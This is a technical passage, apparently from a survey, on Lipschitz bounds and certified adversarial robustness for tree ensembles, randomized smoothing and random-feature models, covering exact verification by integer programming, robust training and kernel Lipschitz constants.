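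In another experiment, they ran an existing verification tool on a published boosted classifier, around 2,200 test inputs. It found 258 places where a small change reversed the prediction. In 35 of them, nearby training examples had different labels, so we would expect a boundary. In 137, all the nearby training examples had the same label, and the other 86 had too few nearby examples to judge. By this test, many of the model's jumps do not match any change in the training labels, although labels at a few points cannot rule out a real boundary between them.

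### Averaging over many trees

Averaging trees makes the jumps smaller. If one tree in a forest of 100 jumps by 1 at some threshold and the others do not change there, the forest's prediction jumps by 0.01, but its Lipschitz constant is still infinite. Jumps can also add up when many trees use the same threshold. They disappear only if they cancel exactly.

With infinitely many random trees, the average can be continuous. Suppose each tree splits once on an input $x$ between 0 and 1, returning 0 if $x < T$ and 1 if $x \ge T$, where $T$ is a random threshold. The average prediction at $x$ is then the probability that $T \le x$. If $T$ is uniform between 0 and 1, this average is $x$, which has Lipschitz constant 1. If $T$ can take only finitely many values, the average jumps at each of them.

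Ordinary random forests are of the second kind. As Biau and colleagues describe, the standard algorithm places each threshold halfway between two neighbouring data points. A fixed training set has only finitely many such midpoints, even counting those from every possible subsample. The average over all the trees the algorithm could grow is therefore still constant on boxes, with jumps between them.

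Some algorithms draw thresholds from a continuous range instead. Extra-Trees draws $K$ random splits and keeps the one that fits the data best. Deng and colleagues used it with 50 trees, so their forests still had jumps before softening. Dombry and Duchamps (2023), in *Infinitesimal gradient boosting*, study a variant that chooses among the $K$ splits at random, with higher probabilities for better ones. For a single input between 0 and 1 and a single split, the average over infinitely many of these trees is Lipschitz. A tree gives two values $x$ and $y$ of this input different predictions only if its threshold falls between them. At least one of the $K$ candidates must then fall there, which has probability at most $K|x-y|$. If the leaf values span a range $R$, the average changes by at most $KR|x-y|$.

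Dombry and Duchamps use these trees to analyse boosting with a very small learning rate, the factor by which the algorithm shrinks each tree before adding it. They let the learning rate go to zero and the number of trees grow in proportion to its inverse. In this limit, the model follows a smooth path through a space of continuous functions. Any model a computer can train has a positive learning rate and finitely many trees, so it still has jumps.

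They also prove that the average tree is Lipschitz, but as a function of the training responses, not of the input. An ordinary tree is not, because a tiny change in one response can change which split is best and so alter the whole tree. Choosing splits at random with smoothly varying probabilities removes that instability.

A continuous average need not be Lipschitz in the input. If the random threshold $T$ has density $1/(2\sqrt t)$ between 0 and 1, the average of the single-split trees is $\sqrt x$, whose slope is unbounded near 0. This can happen even when every threshold is uniform within the cell that it divides. Suppose the first threshold is uniform between 0 and 1, the second is uniform between 0 and the first, and the tree returns 0 below the second threshold and 1 above it. The second threshold is then the product of two independent uniform numbers, and the average prediction is

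$$P(T\le x)=x-x\ln x.$$

This function is continuous and rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is $-\ln x$, which grows without limit as $x$ approaches 0. The slope grows very slowly, reaching only about 9 at $x=0.0001$.

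## Guaranteeing the robustness of tree ensembles without a Lipschitz constant

A tree ensemble with an infinite Lipschitz constant still has a positive certified radius at almost every input. If an input is not on a threshold, the prediction is constant in a box around it, so a small enough change to the input has no effect. The certified radius is the distance from the input to the nearest region with another class, and it can be computed without a Lipschitz constant.

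### A single tree

Each leaf of a tree covers a box defined by an interval for each feature. To reach the box with the smallest change, an attacker moves each feature that lies outside its interval to the nearest endpoint and leaves the others unchanged. The size of this change, in whatever norm we choose, is the distance to the leaf. The smallest distance to a leaf with another class is the largest certifiable radius.

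The earlier tree splits at $x_2=2.3$ and, above that value, at $x_1=7.1$, with leaf values 2, 5 and 9. If the class is "high" when the output exceeds 6, only the leaf with $x_1>7.1$ and $x_2>2.3$ is high. From $(5,3)$ the attacker must raise $x_1$ by 2.1, so the radius is 2.1 in every $p$-norm. The other threshold is only 0.7 away, but crossing it lowers the output from 5 to 2, which does not change the class. From $(5,1)$ the attacker must raise $x_1$ by 2.1 and $x_2$ by 1.3, so the radius is 2.1 in the $\infty$-norm, 2.47 in the 2-norm and 3.4 in the 1-norm.

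The calculation visits each leaf once, so it is fast even for a large tree.

### Why many trees are harder

An ensemble is constant on each intersection of its trees' boxes. With 100 trees of 8 leaves each, there are $8^{100}\approx2\times10^{90}$ ways to pick one leaf from each tree. Most of these combinations are empty because their boxes do not overlap, but a program still has to find the ones that matter.

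Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, prove that deciding whether a tree ensemble gives any input a positive score is NP-complete. They start from 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause looks like "A or not B or C". For $m$ clauses they build $m$ trees. Each tree tests the three variables of its clause, returns $-m$ on the one path where the clause is false, and returns 1 on every other path. If an assignment satisfies all the clauses, the scores add up to $m$. If it violates any clause, they add up to at most $-m+(m-1)=-1$. An algorithm that decides whether a positive score is possible therefore also solves 3-SAT.

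Boosted stumps avoid this difficulty when the attacker's limit applies to each input separately, because the exact test described earlier treats the inputs one by one. The difficulty arises again with trees of only two levels, because they can count how many two-variable clauses an assignment satisfies, and finding the largest possible count is also NP-hard.

### Exact verification by integer programming

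A hardness proof concerns the worst case, and the ensembles people train may be easier. Kantchelian and colleagues write the search for the nearest input that the ensemble assigns to a different class as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. There is good commercial software for such problems.

The program has a variable $p$ for every threshold in the ensemble, equal to 1 if the altered input lies below the threshold and 0 otherwise. For thresholds $\tau_1<\dots<\tau_K$ on the same input, the constraints $p_1\le\dots\le p_K$ rule out impossible combinations, such as a value below 0.4 but not below 0.6. Each leaf also has a variable, which further constraints set to 1 if the $p$ variables lead to that leaf and 0 otherwise. The ensemble's score is a linear function of the leaf variables, and a final constraint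 requires its sign to be opposite to that of the original input's score. The solver minimizes the distance between the two inputs, which for most norms is a weighted sum of the $p$ variables.

The ordering constraints do real work. Suppose one tree returns $-1$ for $x<0.4$ and 2 otherwise, while another returns 2 for $x<0.6$ and $-1$ otherwise. With $p_1$ for the threshold 0.4 and $p_2$ for 0.6, the score is

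$$(2-3p_1)+(3p_2-1)=1+3(p_2-p_1).$$

Because $p_1\le p_2$, the score is never below 1 and the class never changes. Without that constraint, the solver could set $p_1=1$ and $p_2=0$ and report a score of $-2$, which no input produces.

Kantchelian and colleagues applied the method to models that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. A boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees and a random forest of 80 each misclassified at most 0.25% of the test images. On 100 images that every model classified correctly, smaller changes were enough to fool the two tree ensembles than any other model, whether the researchers counted altered pixels or used any of three $p$-norms. The results for the neural network and one other model came from the best attack the researchers could find, so those two may be less robust than they appeared. But the tree ensembles were also less robust than the linear classifiers, for which the researchers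 computed the smallest changes exactly.

Tree ensembles can also be very robust without robust training. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) trained a random forest of 100 trees and a boosted ensemble of 300 in the ordinary way to detect attacks in network traffic. The attacker could change 42 of the 82 inputs, mainly those that depend on what its own computer sends, and could roughly double a typical one. Counts had to remain whole numbers, and averages had to stay between their minimum and maximum. The solver proved that the forest would still detect at least 99.8% of the attack records tested, and the boosted ensemble 100.0%. When the attacker could multiply a typical input by five, the figures were 98.8% and 99.3%. Zaro suspects that many splits use inputs the attacker cannot change, but did not test this.

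These certificates cover only a box around each known attack. When Zaro left a whole family of attacks out of the training data, the forest detected 76.2% of that family on average and the boosted ensemble 40.2%.

### Attacks that fail because the model is flat

Testing a tree ensemble with attacks, rather than an exact method, can badly overstate its robustness, because many attacks follow slopes and a tree's slope is 0 almost everywhere. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured the accuracy of a boosted ensemble for detecting phishing addresses, averaged over attack sizes from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per input. Under ZOO, an attack that estimates slopes from tiny changes to the input, the average was 0.98, practically the same as without an attack. Under Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, it was 0.36. Both results come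 from single runs on 300 examples, but the gap is too wide to be noise.

Even so, the practical danger may be smaller than 0.36 suggests. Rajhans and Khawarev say each input has two or three possible values. If these values are evenly spaced, they are at least one standard deviation apart, so a change of 0.3 cannot turn one into another. The attack shows how close the thresholds are to the data, but the altered inputs need not correspond to any real web address.

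### Searching the whole input space for glitches

The integer programs above start from a given input, but Chandra and colleagues adapted them to search the whole input space for glitches, the sudden dips and spikes described earlier. Their program contains three copies of the variables, one for each point that defines a glitch. The bound of $L/2$ on a glitch's magnitude is infinite for trees, because $L$ is, so only a search can rule out large glitches.

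Chandra and colleagues prove that deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. Three levels of each tree evaluate a clause of a 3-SAT problem, and the remaining level tests a control input. Moving the control input through three nearby values produces a glitch, which reaches the given magnitude only if some assignment satisfies every clause. In practice, their tool handled most of the benchmark models, up to 1,000 trees of depth 8, within about an hour and a half, and found glitches in nearly all of them.

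Glitches are much rarer than ordinary robustness violations. The classifier with 258 violations around 2,200 test inputs had 34 glitches in the same neighbourhoods. Another model had 2,352 violations and no glitches, and nearly all of its violations occurred where training examples with different labels lay close together. A glitch is therefore a better sign than a robustness violation that something is wrong with the model, as the oncologists' verdict on the breast-cancer ensemble also suggests. But checking for glitches is a poor test of robustness, because an input very close to a single threshold can change class under a tiny perturbation even when there is no glitch nearby.

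### Training trees that are easy to certify

Solving an integer program for every example at every step of training would take far too long. For trees, Andriushchenko and Hein replace the exact worst case with a bound in which each tree gets its own worst change. With labels $y=\pm1$ and trees $f_1,\dots,f_T$,

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}y\sum_tf_t(x+\delta)\;\ge\;\sum_t\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}yf_t(x+\delta).$$

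Computing the right-hand side requires checking only the leaves within reach in each tree. If the result is positive, the prediction is certified; otherwise, the test is inconclusive. In the two-tree example above, with $x=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the bound is $-2$ although the true minimum is 1.

They grow each new tree to reduce the loss that this bound implies. When they consider a split, they count an example within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold as being on whichever side is worse. For a fixed threshold, finding the best outputs for the two sides is a convex problem, as it is for stumps. They then prune the tree so that adding it always lowers the bound on the loss. Training time, however, can grow with the square of the number of examples.

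The table gives their results for trees of depth 4, with inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The last two columns show certified robust accuracy at radius $\varepsilon$, first from integer programming and then from the bound.

| Task | $\varepsilon$ | Training | Accuracy | Certified, exact | Certified, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | ordinary | 99.3% | 19.0% | 18.2% |
| | | robust | 99.3% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
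| Diabetes | 0.05 | ordinary | 77.3% | 44.8% | 38.3% |
| | | robust | 72.7% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| Speed signs, 30 or 70 | 8/255 | ordinary | 85.8% | 68.6% | 67.4% |
| | | robust | 86.2% | 79.1% | 78.6% |
| Digits, 2 or 6 | 0.3 | ordinary | 99.6% | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| | | robust | 99.3% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

Robust training raises the certified share and closes most of the gap between the bound and the exact value. In the digit models, it does this by placing almost all thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7. Most pixels in these images are fully black or fully white, with values of 0 or 1, so a change of 0.3 can't move them across those thresholds. Ordinary training often places thresholds close to 0 or 1, where a very small change can cross them.

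Trees are less suited to harder images. On all ten digits, Andriushchenko and Hein certified an accuracy of 87.5% at $\varepsilon=0.3$, compared with 92% for the best neural network in their comparison. On CIFAR-10 at $8/255$, they certified 25.3%, and the trees' accuracy without an attack was only 41.5%.

The norm used in training also matters. Kantchelian and colleagues hardened their boosted ensemble by adding images with up to 28 altered pixels to the training data in every boosting round. It became the most robust model in their study as measured by the number of altered pixels, but more fragile than before in the other three norms.

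A more recent comparison, *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025), tested several robust training methods on six datasets of up to 10,000 examples. Two kinds of random forest gave the best trade-off between training time and accuracy, both with and without attacks. Both score each candidate split by what happens if an attacker pushes nearby examples across it. But the methods that trained quickly and performed well typically produced models that took a long time to verify. Verification time also rose steeply with the depth and number of trees. Using a forest with a tenth of the trees for the preliminary step of choosing a sensible $\varepsilon$ could cut the time for that step by a factor of 10 to more than 1,000.

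### How averaging over noise turns boundedness into a Lipschitz bound

A bounded function need not be Lipschitz, but its average over Gaussian noise always is. Let $h$ take values in $[0,1]$, let $Z$ be a vector of independent standard normal numbers, and define

$$\hat h(x)=\mathbb E\big[h(x+\sigma Z)\big].$$

The smoothed function $\hat h$ has a gradient everywhere, even if $h$ jumps, because the derivative can fall on the smooth density of the noise instead of on $h$. Its slope in the direction of a unit vector $u$ is

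$$u\cdot\nabla\hat h(x)=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb E\big[(u\cdot Z)\,h(x+\sigma Z)\big].$$

Since $h$ lies between 0 and 1, this is largest if $h$ equals 1 wherever $u\cdot Z$ is positive and 0 elsewhere. The number $s=u\cdot Z$ is itself standard normal, so

$$u\cdot\nabla\hat h(x)\le\frac1\sigma\int_0^\infty\frac{s\,e^{-s^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,ds=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx\frac{0.4}{\sigma}.$$

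*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) derives the constant in this way for $\sigma=1$. *GREAT Score* (2023) gives a bound twice as large, which is valid but not the best possible for functions with values between 0 and 1. The step activation attains the smaller bound, because its average is the normal distribution function of $x/\sigma$, whose slope at 0 is $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$.

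The bound does not depend on the number of inputs or on how rough $h$ is. For a tree ensemble whose outputs span a range $R$, it is $R/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$. Boundedness, which Deng and colleagues gave as a reason why trees are Lipschitz, is therefore enough to make the ensemble Lipschitz once we average over noise.

For a classifier, let $h$ be 1 where the model chooses a given class and 0 elsewhere, so that $\hat h$ is that class's share of the vote. With a share of 0.9 and $\sigma=0.5$, the share must fall by 0.4 before the class can lose its majority, and the bound gives a radius of 0.50. The standard formula for smoothing gives 0.64. It does better because the slope can reach its maximum only where the vote is evenly split. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) states the sharper inequality for $\sigma=1$. For general $\sigma$ it reads

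$$\|\nabla\hat h(x)\|_2\le\frac1\sigma\,\psi\big(\Psi^{-1}(\hat h(x))\big),$$

where $\psi$ is the standard normal density and $\Psi$ its distribution function. At a share of 0.9 the right-hand side is only $0.18/\sigma$. By the chain rule, $\Psi^{-1}(\hat h)$ then has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$, which is the fact behind the standard formula.

### Smoothing stumps without sampling

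Randomized smoothing usually estimates the vote share from perhaps 100,000 noisy copies of each input, which limits the radius it can certify. At 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote from 100,000 copies certifies a radius of no more than about $3.8\sigma$.

*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) avoids sampling by using the fact that each stump depends on only one input. The method combines all the stumps that use the same input into one step function. The outputs of these functions are independent because the noise on different inputs is independent. The normal distribution gives the probability of each step, and the algorithm builds up the distribution of the total by adding one input at a time. It rounds the leaf values to a grid, typically of 100 values, to limit the number of possible totals.

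Suppose three stumps, each on a different input, decide by majority vote, and each votes "yes" with probability 0.9 under the noise. After two inputs, the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 yes votes are 0.01, 0.18 and 0.81. After the third, the probability of at least two yes votes is $0.243+0.729=0.972$. The certified radius is therefore $\sigma\Psi^{-1}(0.972)\approx1.91\sigma$, and it holds with certainty.

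This certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which is a different model from the original. In the example, each input is $1.28\sigma$ from its threshold, and the original majority changes when two inputs cross their thresholds, at a Euclidean distance of $1.81\sigma$. The smoothed classifier's certificate extends slightly beyond that distance because its decision boundary is further away.

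The gain is largest for Euclidean changes, where exact verification of the original stumps is NP-complete. Horváth and colleagues certified about 2,000 digit images in a total of 1.2 seconds, using an ensemble of more than 500 stumps. They report certified accuracies up to four times those of earlier methods for tree-based models. Their method also handles changes to a few categorical inputs, such as a person's occupation, by assuming the worst case for those and smoothing only the numerical inputs. The exact calculation relies on each stump using a single input. In a deeper tree, a leaf depends on several inputs, so the output can no longer be split into one part per input.

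### A Lipschitz bound in the forest's own metric

Smoothing changes the model but keeps the usual distance between inputs, while Mahler (2026) changes both in *Kernel of Partition Paths*. The features record which nodes of the forest an input passes through, and a linear model with weights $w$ combines them into a score. If $\delta(x,x')$ is the weighted distance between the paths of two inputs through the trees, their features are a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{\delta(x,x')}$ apart, so their scores differ by at most $\|w\|_2\sqrt{\delta(x,x')}$.

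This is a true Lipschitz bound, and dividing the score by $\|w\|_2$ gives a certified radius in the forest's metric. But an arbitrarily small change to an input can carry it across a threshold near the root and onto an entirely different path, so this radius gives no lower bound on how far an attacker must move the input. It also applies only to the linear model, not to the forest that supplied the nodes.

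## Random features: bounded weights and the readout

A random-feature model with a Lipschitz activation is Lipschitz for every draw of its hidden weights. Its Lipschitz constant depends on both the random hidden weights and the trained readout weights, but Deng and colleagues mention only the hidden weights in their argument.

### The model and its Lipschitz bound

*Additive function approximation in the brain* (Harris, 2019) traces fixed random weights to Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron, a model of the retina. Rahimi and Recht introduced the modern version in 2007 to speed up kernel methods. These methods compare each new input with every training example, using a kernel $k(x,x')$ that measures how similar two inputs are. Fitting a kernel method directly to $n$ examples takes time proportional to $n^3$. With $D$ random features, it takes time proportional to $nD^2$, which is 10,000 times less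 for $n=100{,}000$ and $D=1{,}000$.

The classic features are cosines:

$$\phi(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac2D}\,\cos(W^\top x+b),\qquad f(x)=\phi(x)^\top\beta .$$

As before, the entries of $W$ (now with $d$ rows and $D$ columns) are independent standard normal numbers, and those of $b$ are uniform between 0 and $2\pi$. (The formula given earlier has no factor $1/\sqrt D$. Moving this factor into $\beta$ gives the same functions.) If $w_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W$, the product rule for cosines gives

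$$\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')=\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^D\Big[\cos\big(w_i\cdot(x-x')\big)+\cos\big(w_i\cdot(x+x')+2b_i\big)\Big].$$

As $D$ grows, the second cosine averages to zero because $b_i$ is uniform. The first averages to the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2}$, so linear regression on the features approximates regression with that kernel.

The slope of the cosine is never larger than 1 in size, so

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|_2\le\sqrt{\tfrac2D}\,\|W^\top(x-y)\|_2\le\sqrt{\tfrac2D}\,\|W\|\,\|x-y\|_2,$$

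where $\|W\|$ is the spectral norm. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as Harris notes, the output changes by at most $\|\beta\|_2$ times the change in the features. Together these steps, an instance of the composition rule, give

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le\sqrt{\tfrac2D}\;\|\beta\|_2\,\|W\| .$$

### What "with high probability" refers to

Deng and colleagues state that a random-feature model is "Lipschitz with high probability" if the weight distribution has a finite second moment, that is, if the average squared weight is finite. For a fixed number of features, the model is Lipschitz for every draw of $W$, even if the second moment is infinite, because $W$ has finitely many entries, all finite, and so $\|W\|$ is finite.

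Probability comes in only when we choose a bound before drawing the weights. A normal variable can take any value, so whatever number we choose, there is some chance that $\|W\|$ will exceed it. Random matrix theory shows how small this chance is. For a matrix of independent standard normal numbers,

$$P\big(\|W\|>\sqrt d+\sqrt D+t\big)\le e^{-t^2/2}.$$

For any fixed unit vector $u$, the vector $W^\top u$ has $D$ independent standard normal entries, so its length is about $\sqrt D$. Choosing the worst $u$ after seeing $W$ increases this length by roughly $\sqrt d$. With $d=100$ inputs and $D=1{,}000$ features, $\sqrt d+\sqrt D\approx10+31.6\approx42$.

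To get a bound that always holds, Deng and colleagues propose truncating the entries of $W$, for instance to the interval from $-4$ to $4$. The spectral norm is at most the square root of the sum of all the squared entries, so truncation guarantees

$$\|W\|\le4\sqrt{dD}\approx1{,}265 .$$

A matrix whose entries are all 4 attains this value, so the limit on the entries alone can't give a better bound. But a random draw has a much smaller norm, near 42. On average only about 6 of its 100,000 entries lie outside the interval, so truncation hardly changes the matrix or its norm. This fits the remark by Deng and colleagues that truncation often leaves performance almost unchanged.

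A better solution is to calculate $\|W\|$ after drawing the weights, which takes a fraction of a second for a matrix of this size.

| Bound on $\Vert W\Vert$ for $d=100$, $D=1{,}000$ | Value | When it holds | $\sqrt{2/D}\,\Vert W\Vert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random matrix theory, $t=5$ | 46.6 | except with probability below 0.000004 | 2.1 |
| Truncation to $[-4,4]$ | 1,265 | always | 57 |
| Calculated from the draw | about 42 | always, for that draw | about 1.9 |

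### The readout weights

In Appendix E.1 of their paper, Deng and colleagues write the random-feature model as $\sigma(W^\top x+b)$, without $\beta$. The omission matters because multiplying $\beta$ by 1,000 multiplies the Lipschitz constant by 1,000 and leaves $W$ unchanged. Each model is Lipschitz, but no single bound covers all models with the same $W$.

Training determines how large $\beta$ becomes. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose rows are the features of the $n$ training inputs. If there are enough features to fit every label exactly, gradient descent from $\beta=0$ converges to the shortest $\beta$ that does so, as Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, recall:

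$$\beta=\Phi^\top(\Phi\Phi^\top)^{-1}y .$$

The vector $\beta$ is long if inputs with nearly the same features have different labels. Suppose two training inputs are 0.01 apart and have labels $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. With many cosine features, $\Phi\Phi^\top$ is close to the Gaussian kernel matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and $e^{-0.00005}$ elsewhere. Its eigenvalue in the direction of the labels is about 0.00005, so $\|\beta\|^2\approx0.5/0.00005=10{,}000$ and $\|\beta\|\approx100$. Any function that fits both labels has a slope of at least 100 somewhere between the two inputs, so no choice of $W$ could have prevented a steep function here.

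Ridge regularization gives up the exact fit in exchange for a shorter $\beta$. It minimizes

$$\sum_i\big(y_i-\phi(x_i)^\top\beta\big)^2+\lambda\|\beta\|_2^2 .$$

Where the exact fit multiplies a component of the labels by $1/s$, with $s$ a singular value of $\Phi$, ridge regression multiplies it by $s/(s^2+\lambda)$. This factor is never larger than $1/(2\sqrt\lambda)$, so

$$\|\beta\|_2\le\frac{\|y\|_2}{2\sqrt\lambda}.$$

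With 100 labels of $\pm1$ and $\lambda=1$, the readout norm is at most 5. For the $W$ in the table, the model's Lipschitz constant is then at most about 9.3.

In the example with two nearby inputs, $\lambda=0.01$ reduces $\|\beta\|$ from 100 to about 0.5. The predictions at the two inputs then differ by only 0.005, although the labels differ by 1. This is an improvement if the difference in labels was noise, but if it was real, the model no longer reproduces it.

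The normal prior that Deng and colleagues put on $\beta$ acts as a penalty of this kind, although their argument does not use it. If the prior is centred on zero, the posterior mean is the ridge solution with $\lambda$ equal to the noise variance. The posterior is also normal, so $\|\beta\|$ has no upper limit, and a bound chosen in advance again holds only with high probability.

### When the number of features nears the number of data points

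Without regularization, the readout weights are largest when $D$ is close to $n$. The matrix $\Phi$ is then nearly square, and such random matrices usually have some very small singular values. The model has just enough features to fit every label, so the fit must also use the directions with small singular values, which requires large weights.

Studies of this effect mostly measure error on new data, which is indirect evidence about $\|\beta\|$. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019) proves for two simple models that the error of the exact fit with the smallest $\|\beta\|$ peaks when the number of features is close to the sample size, then falls as features are added. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) describes the same peak at $D=n$ for random features with a small ridge penalty. *The generalization error of random features regression* (2019) calculates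 the whole error curve in the limit of many input variables, features and data points.

If we make the simplifying assumption that the features are independent normal variables, we can calculate the readout norm itself. Suppose the labels are pure noise with variance 1, and scale the features by $1/\sqrt D$ as above. By a standard formula for random matrices, the average of $\|\beta\|^2$ is $nD/(D-n-1)$ if $D>n+1$, and $D^2/(n-D-1)$ if $D<n-1$. The square roots of these averages give the following typical values of $\|\beta\|$ for $n=1{,}000$.

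| Number of features $D$ | Typical $\Vert\beta\Vert$ |
|---|---|
| 500 | 22 |
| 990 | 330 |
| 1,010 | 335 |
| 2,000 | 45 |
| 10,000 | 33 |

A ridge penalty removes the peak. The labels have a norm of about 32, so with $\lambda=0.1$ the norm of $\beta$ is at most about 50 for every $D$. Deng and colleagues also stayed well away from $D=n$ in their experiments. Their rule of $\sqrt n\log n$ features gives 46 features for 100 data points and 218 for 1,000.

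### Infinitely many features

As $D$ grows, the model approaches a kernel method, for which the Lipschitz constant of the features can be calculated exactly. In this limit the feature vector of $x$ becomes the function $\varphi(x)=k(x,\cdot)$, and a norm $\|h\|$ on the functions that the kernel generates takes the place of $\|\beta\|$. Reverdi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels*, start from the inequality

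$$\mathrm{Lip}(h)\le\mathrm{Lip}(\varphi)\,\|h\| ,$$

which follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as in the finite case.

For the Gaussian kernel the constant takes one line to find. Let the random weights have standard deviation $\gamma$, so that $k(x,y)=e^{-\gamma^2r^2/2}$ for inputs a distance $r$ apart. Then

$$\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(y)\|^2=k(x,x)+k(y,y)-2k(x,y)=2-2e^{-\gamma^2r^2/2}\le\gamma^2r^2 .$$

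For small $r$ the two sides are nearly equal, so the Lipschitz constant of the features is exactly $\gamma$. In the example with two inputs 0.01 apart, where $\gamma=1$ and the norm is about 100, the inequality gives a bound of about 100. The function is that steep, so the bound is nearly exact here.

Reverdi and colleagues find $\gamma/\sqrt2$ for ReLU features, whereas the usual layerwise bound gives $\gamma$. The factor of $1/\sqrt2$ arises because, at any input, ReLU switches off half of the random units on average, and a unit that is off has slope 0.

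Bounds that treat every random unit separately can be much looser. They depend on the average squared length of a weight vector, which is $d\gamma^2$. For cosine features with 100 inputs and $\gamma=1$, they give $\sqrt2\times10\approx14$, although the true constant is 1. The gap arises because random weight vectors point in different directions, so no single change in the input can align with all of them.

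Reverdi and colleagues' main result for cosine features applies to every continuous kernel that depends only on the difference $x-y$. Each such kernel corresponds to a distribution of random weights. Earlier work had shown that the features are Lipschitz if this distribution has a finite second moment. They prove that this condition is also necessary, and that for kernels with $k(x,x)=1$ the Lipschitz constant is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of the weights' covariance matrix.

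The condition fails for the Laplace kernel $e^{-r}$, whose weights follow a Cauchy distribution. This distribution produces very large values so often that its second moment is infinite. For small $r$,

$$\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(y)\|=\sqrt{2-2e^{-r}}\approx\sqrt{2r},$$

so the features satisfy a Hölder condition with exponent $\tfrac12$ but not a Lipschitz condition.

The Matérn kernels range between these two cases, with a smoothness parameter $\nu$ that is $\tfrac12$ for the Laplace kernel and infinite for the Gaussian. On the standard scale, the constant is $\sqrt{\nu/(\nu-1)}$ for $\nu>1$ and infinite for $\nu\le1$. It is 1.73 at $\nu=1.5$ and 1.29 at $\nu=2.5$.

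A fitted model can still be Lipschitz when the features are not. Kernel regression with the Laplace kernel on $n$ examples returns a sum $\sum_i\alpha_ie^{-\|x-x_i\|}$, and each term has a Lipschitz constant of at most $|\alpha_i|$, so the sum is Lipschitz. But the norm $\|h\|$ alone does not bound the Lipschitz constant. For inputs on a line, the kernel's function space contains functions that behave like $|x|^{0.6}$ near 0, where the slope is unbounded.

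The second moment therefore affects what happens as the number of features $D$ grows, not whether a finite model is Lipschitz. With normal weights, $\sqrt{2/D}\,\|W\|$ converges to $\sqrt2\,\gamma$ as $D$ increases with $d$ fixed. With Cauchy weights, it typically grows like $\sqrt D$ because the largest weights dominate the norm.

### An open question about finite width

Reverdi and colleagues tested whether the Lipschitz constant of $D$ random features converges to that of the infinite feature map. They used inputs between $-1$ and $1$, with features for the Gaussian kernel, a Matérn kernel and ReLU networks. For each $D$, they drew 3,000 sets of weights and, for each set, took the steepest of the slopes at 99 points. The 90th percentile of these values approached the infinite-width constant in all three cases as $D$ grew.

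For cosine features with normal weights and a fixed number of inputs, the answer depends on the domain. At an input $x$ and in the direction of a unit vector $u$, the squared slope of the features is

$$\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^D2\,(w_i\cdot u)^2\sin^2(w_i\cdot x+b_i).$$

This is an average of independent terms, each with mean $\gamma^2$. On a bounded set of inputs, the average converges to $\gamma^2$ at all points and in all directions at once, by the uniform law of large numbers. The law applies because the terms vary continuously and are at most $2\|w_i\|^2$, which has a finite mean. The Lipschitz constant on the set therefore converges to $\gamma$, as in the experiment.

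The smaller constant does not hold on the whole space. By Kronecker's theorem, for almost every draw there are inputs at which all $D$ sines are as close as we like to $1$ or $-1$. The steepest slope is therefore exactly $\sqrt{2/D}\,\|W\|$, which tends to $\sqrt2\,\gamma$ as $D$ grows. With many features, such inputs usually lie extremely far from the origin, so the smaller constant is the relevant one for data in a limited range.

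### Adversarial examples in theory

*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that an efficient algorithm finds adversarial examples in fully connected networks with random weights. One explanation it discusses is that such networks are nearly linear over large regions. This matters because a linear function $a\cdot x$ with $\|a\|=1$ typically has an output of size about 1 on random inputs of length $\sqrt d$, and moving the input by a distance of 1 can cancel that output. For 784 pixels, this distance is only $1/28$ of the input's length.

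The size of an attack relative to the input is also what Bombari and colleagues use to judge robustness. They define the sensitivity of a model at a test input $z$ as

$$S(z)=\|z\|_2\,\|\nabla f(z)\|_2 .$$

An attacker who changes $z$ by 1% of its length can change the output by up to about $0.01\,S(z)$. If outputs have about constant size, a robust model's sensitivity must stay bounded as the number of inputs and the amount of data grow.

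With high probability, random-feature models fitted exactly to $n$ noisy labels provably have sensitivity at least a constant times $n^{1/6}$, however many features they use. This lower bound doubles when the number of training examples grows 64-fold. In the proof, the trained model's gradient at $z$ is a fixed matrix times the label vector. Because the label noise is independent of everything else, its contribution to the gradient cannot systematically cancel the true signal's. The rest of the proof shows that the matrix remains large as features are added.

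The law of robustness, a lower bound for all models, permits low sensitivity once $D$ is well above $nd$. The theorem shows that many random-feature models remain sensitive even then. But it applies only when the labels contain noise, there are far more features than input variables or data points, and $n$ is well below $d^{3/2}$. The activation must also be smooth and have a nonzero average slope over normally distributed inputs. This last condition excludes even functions, including the cosine without random phases.

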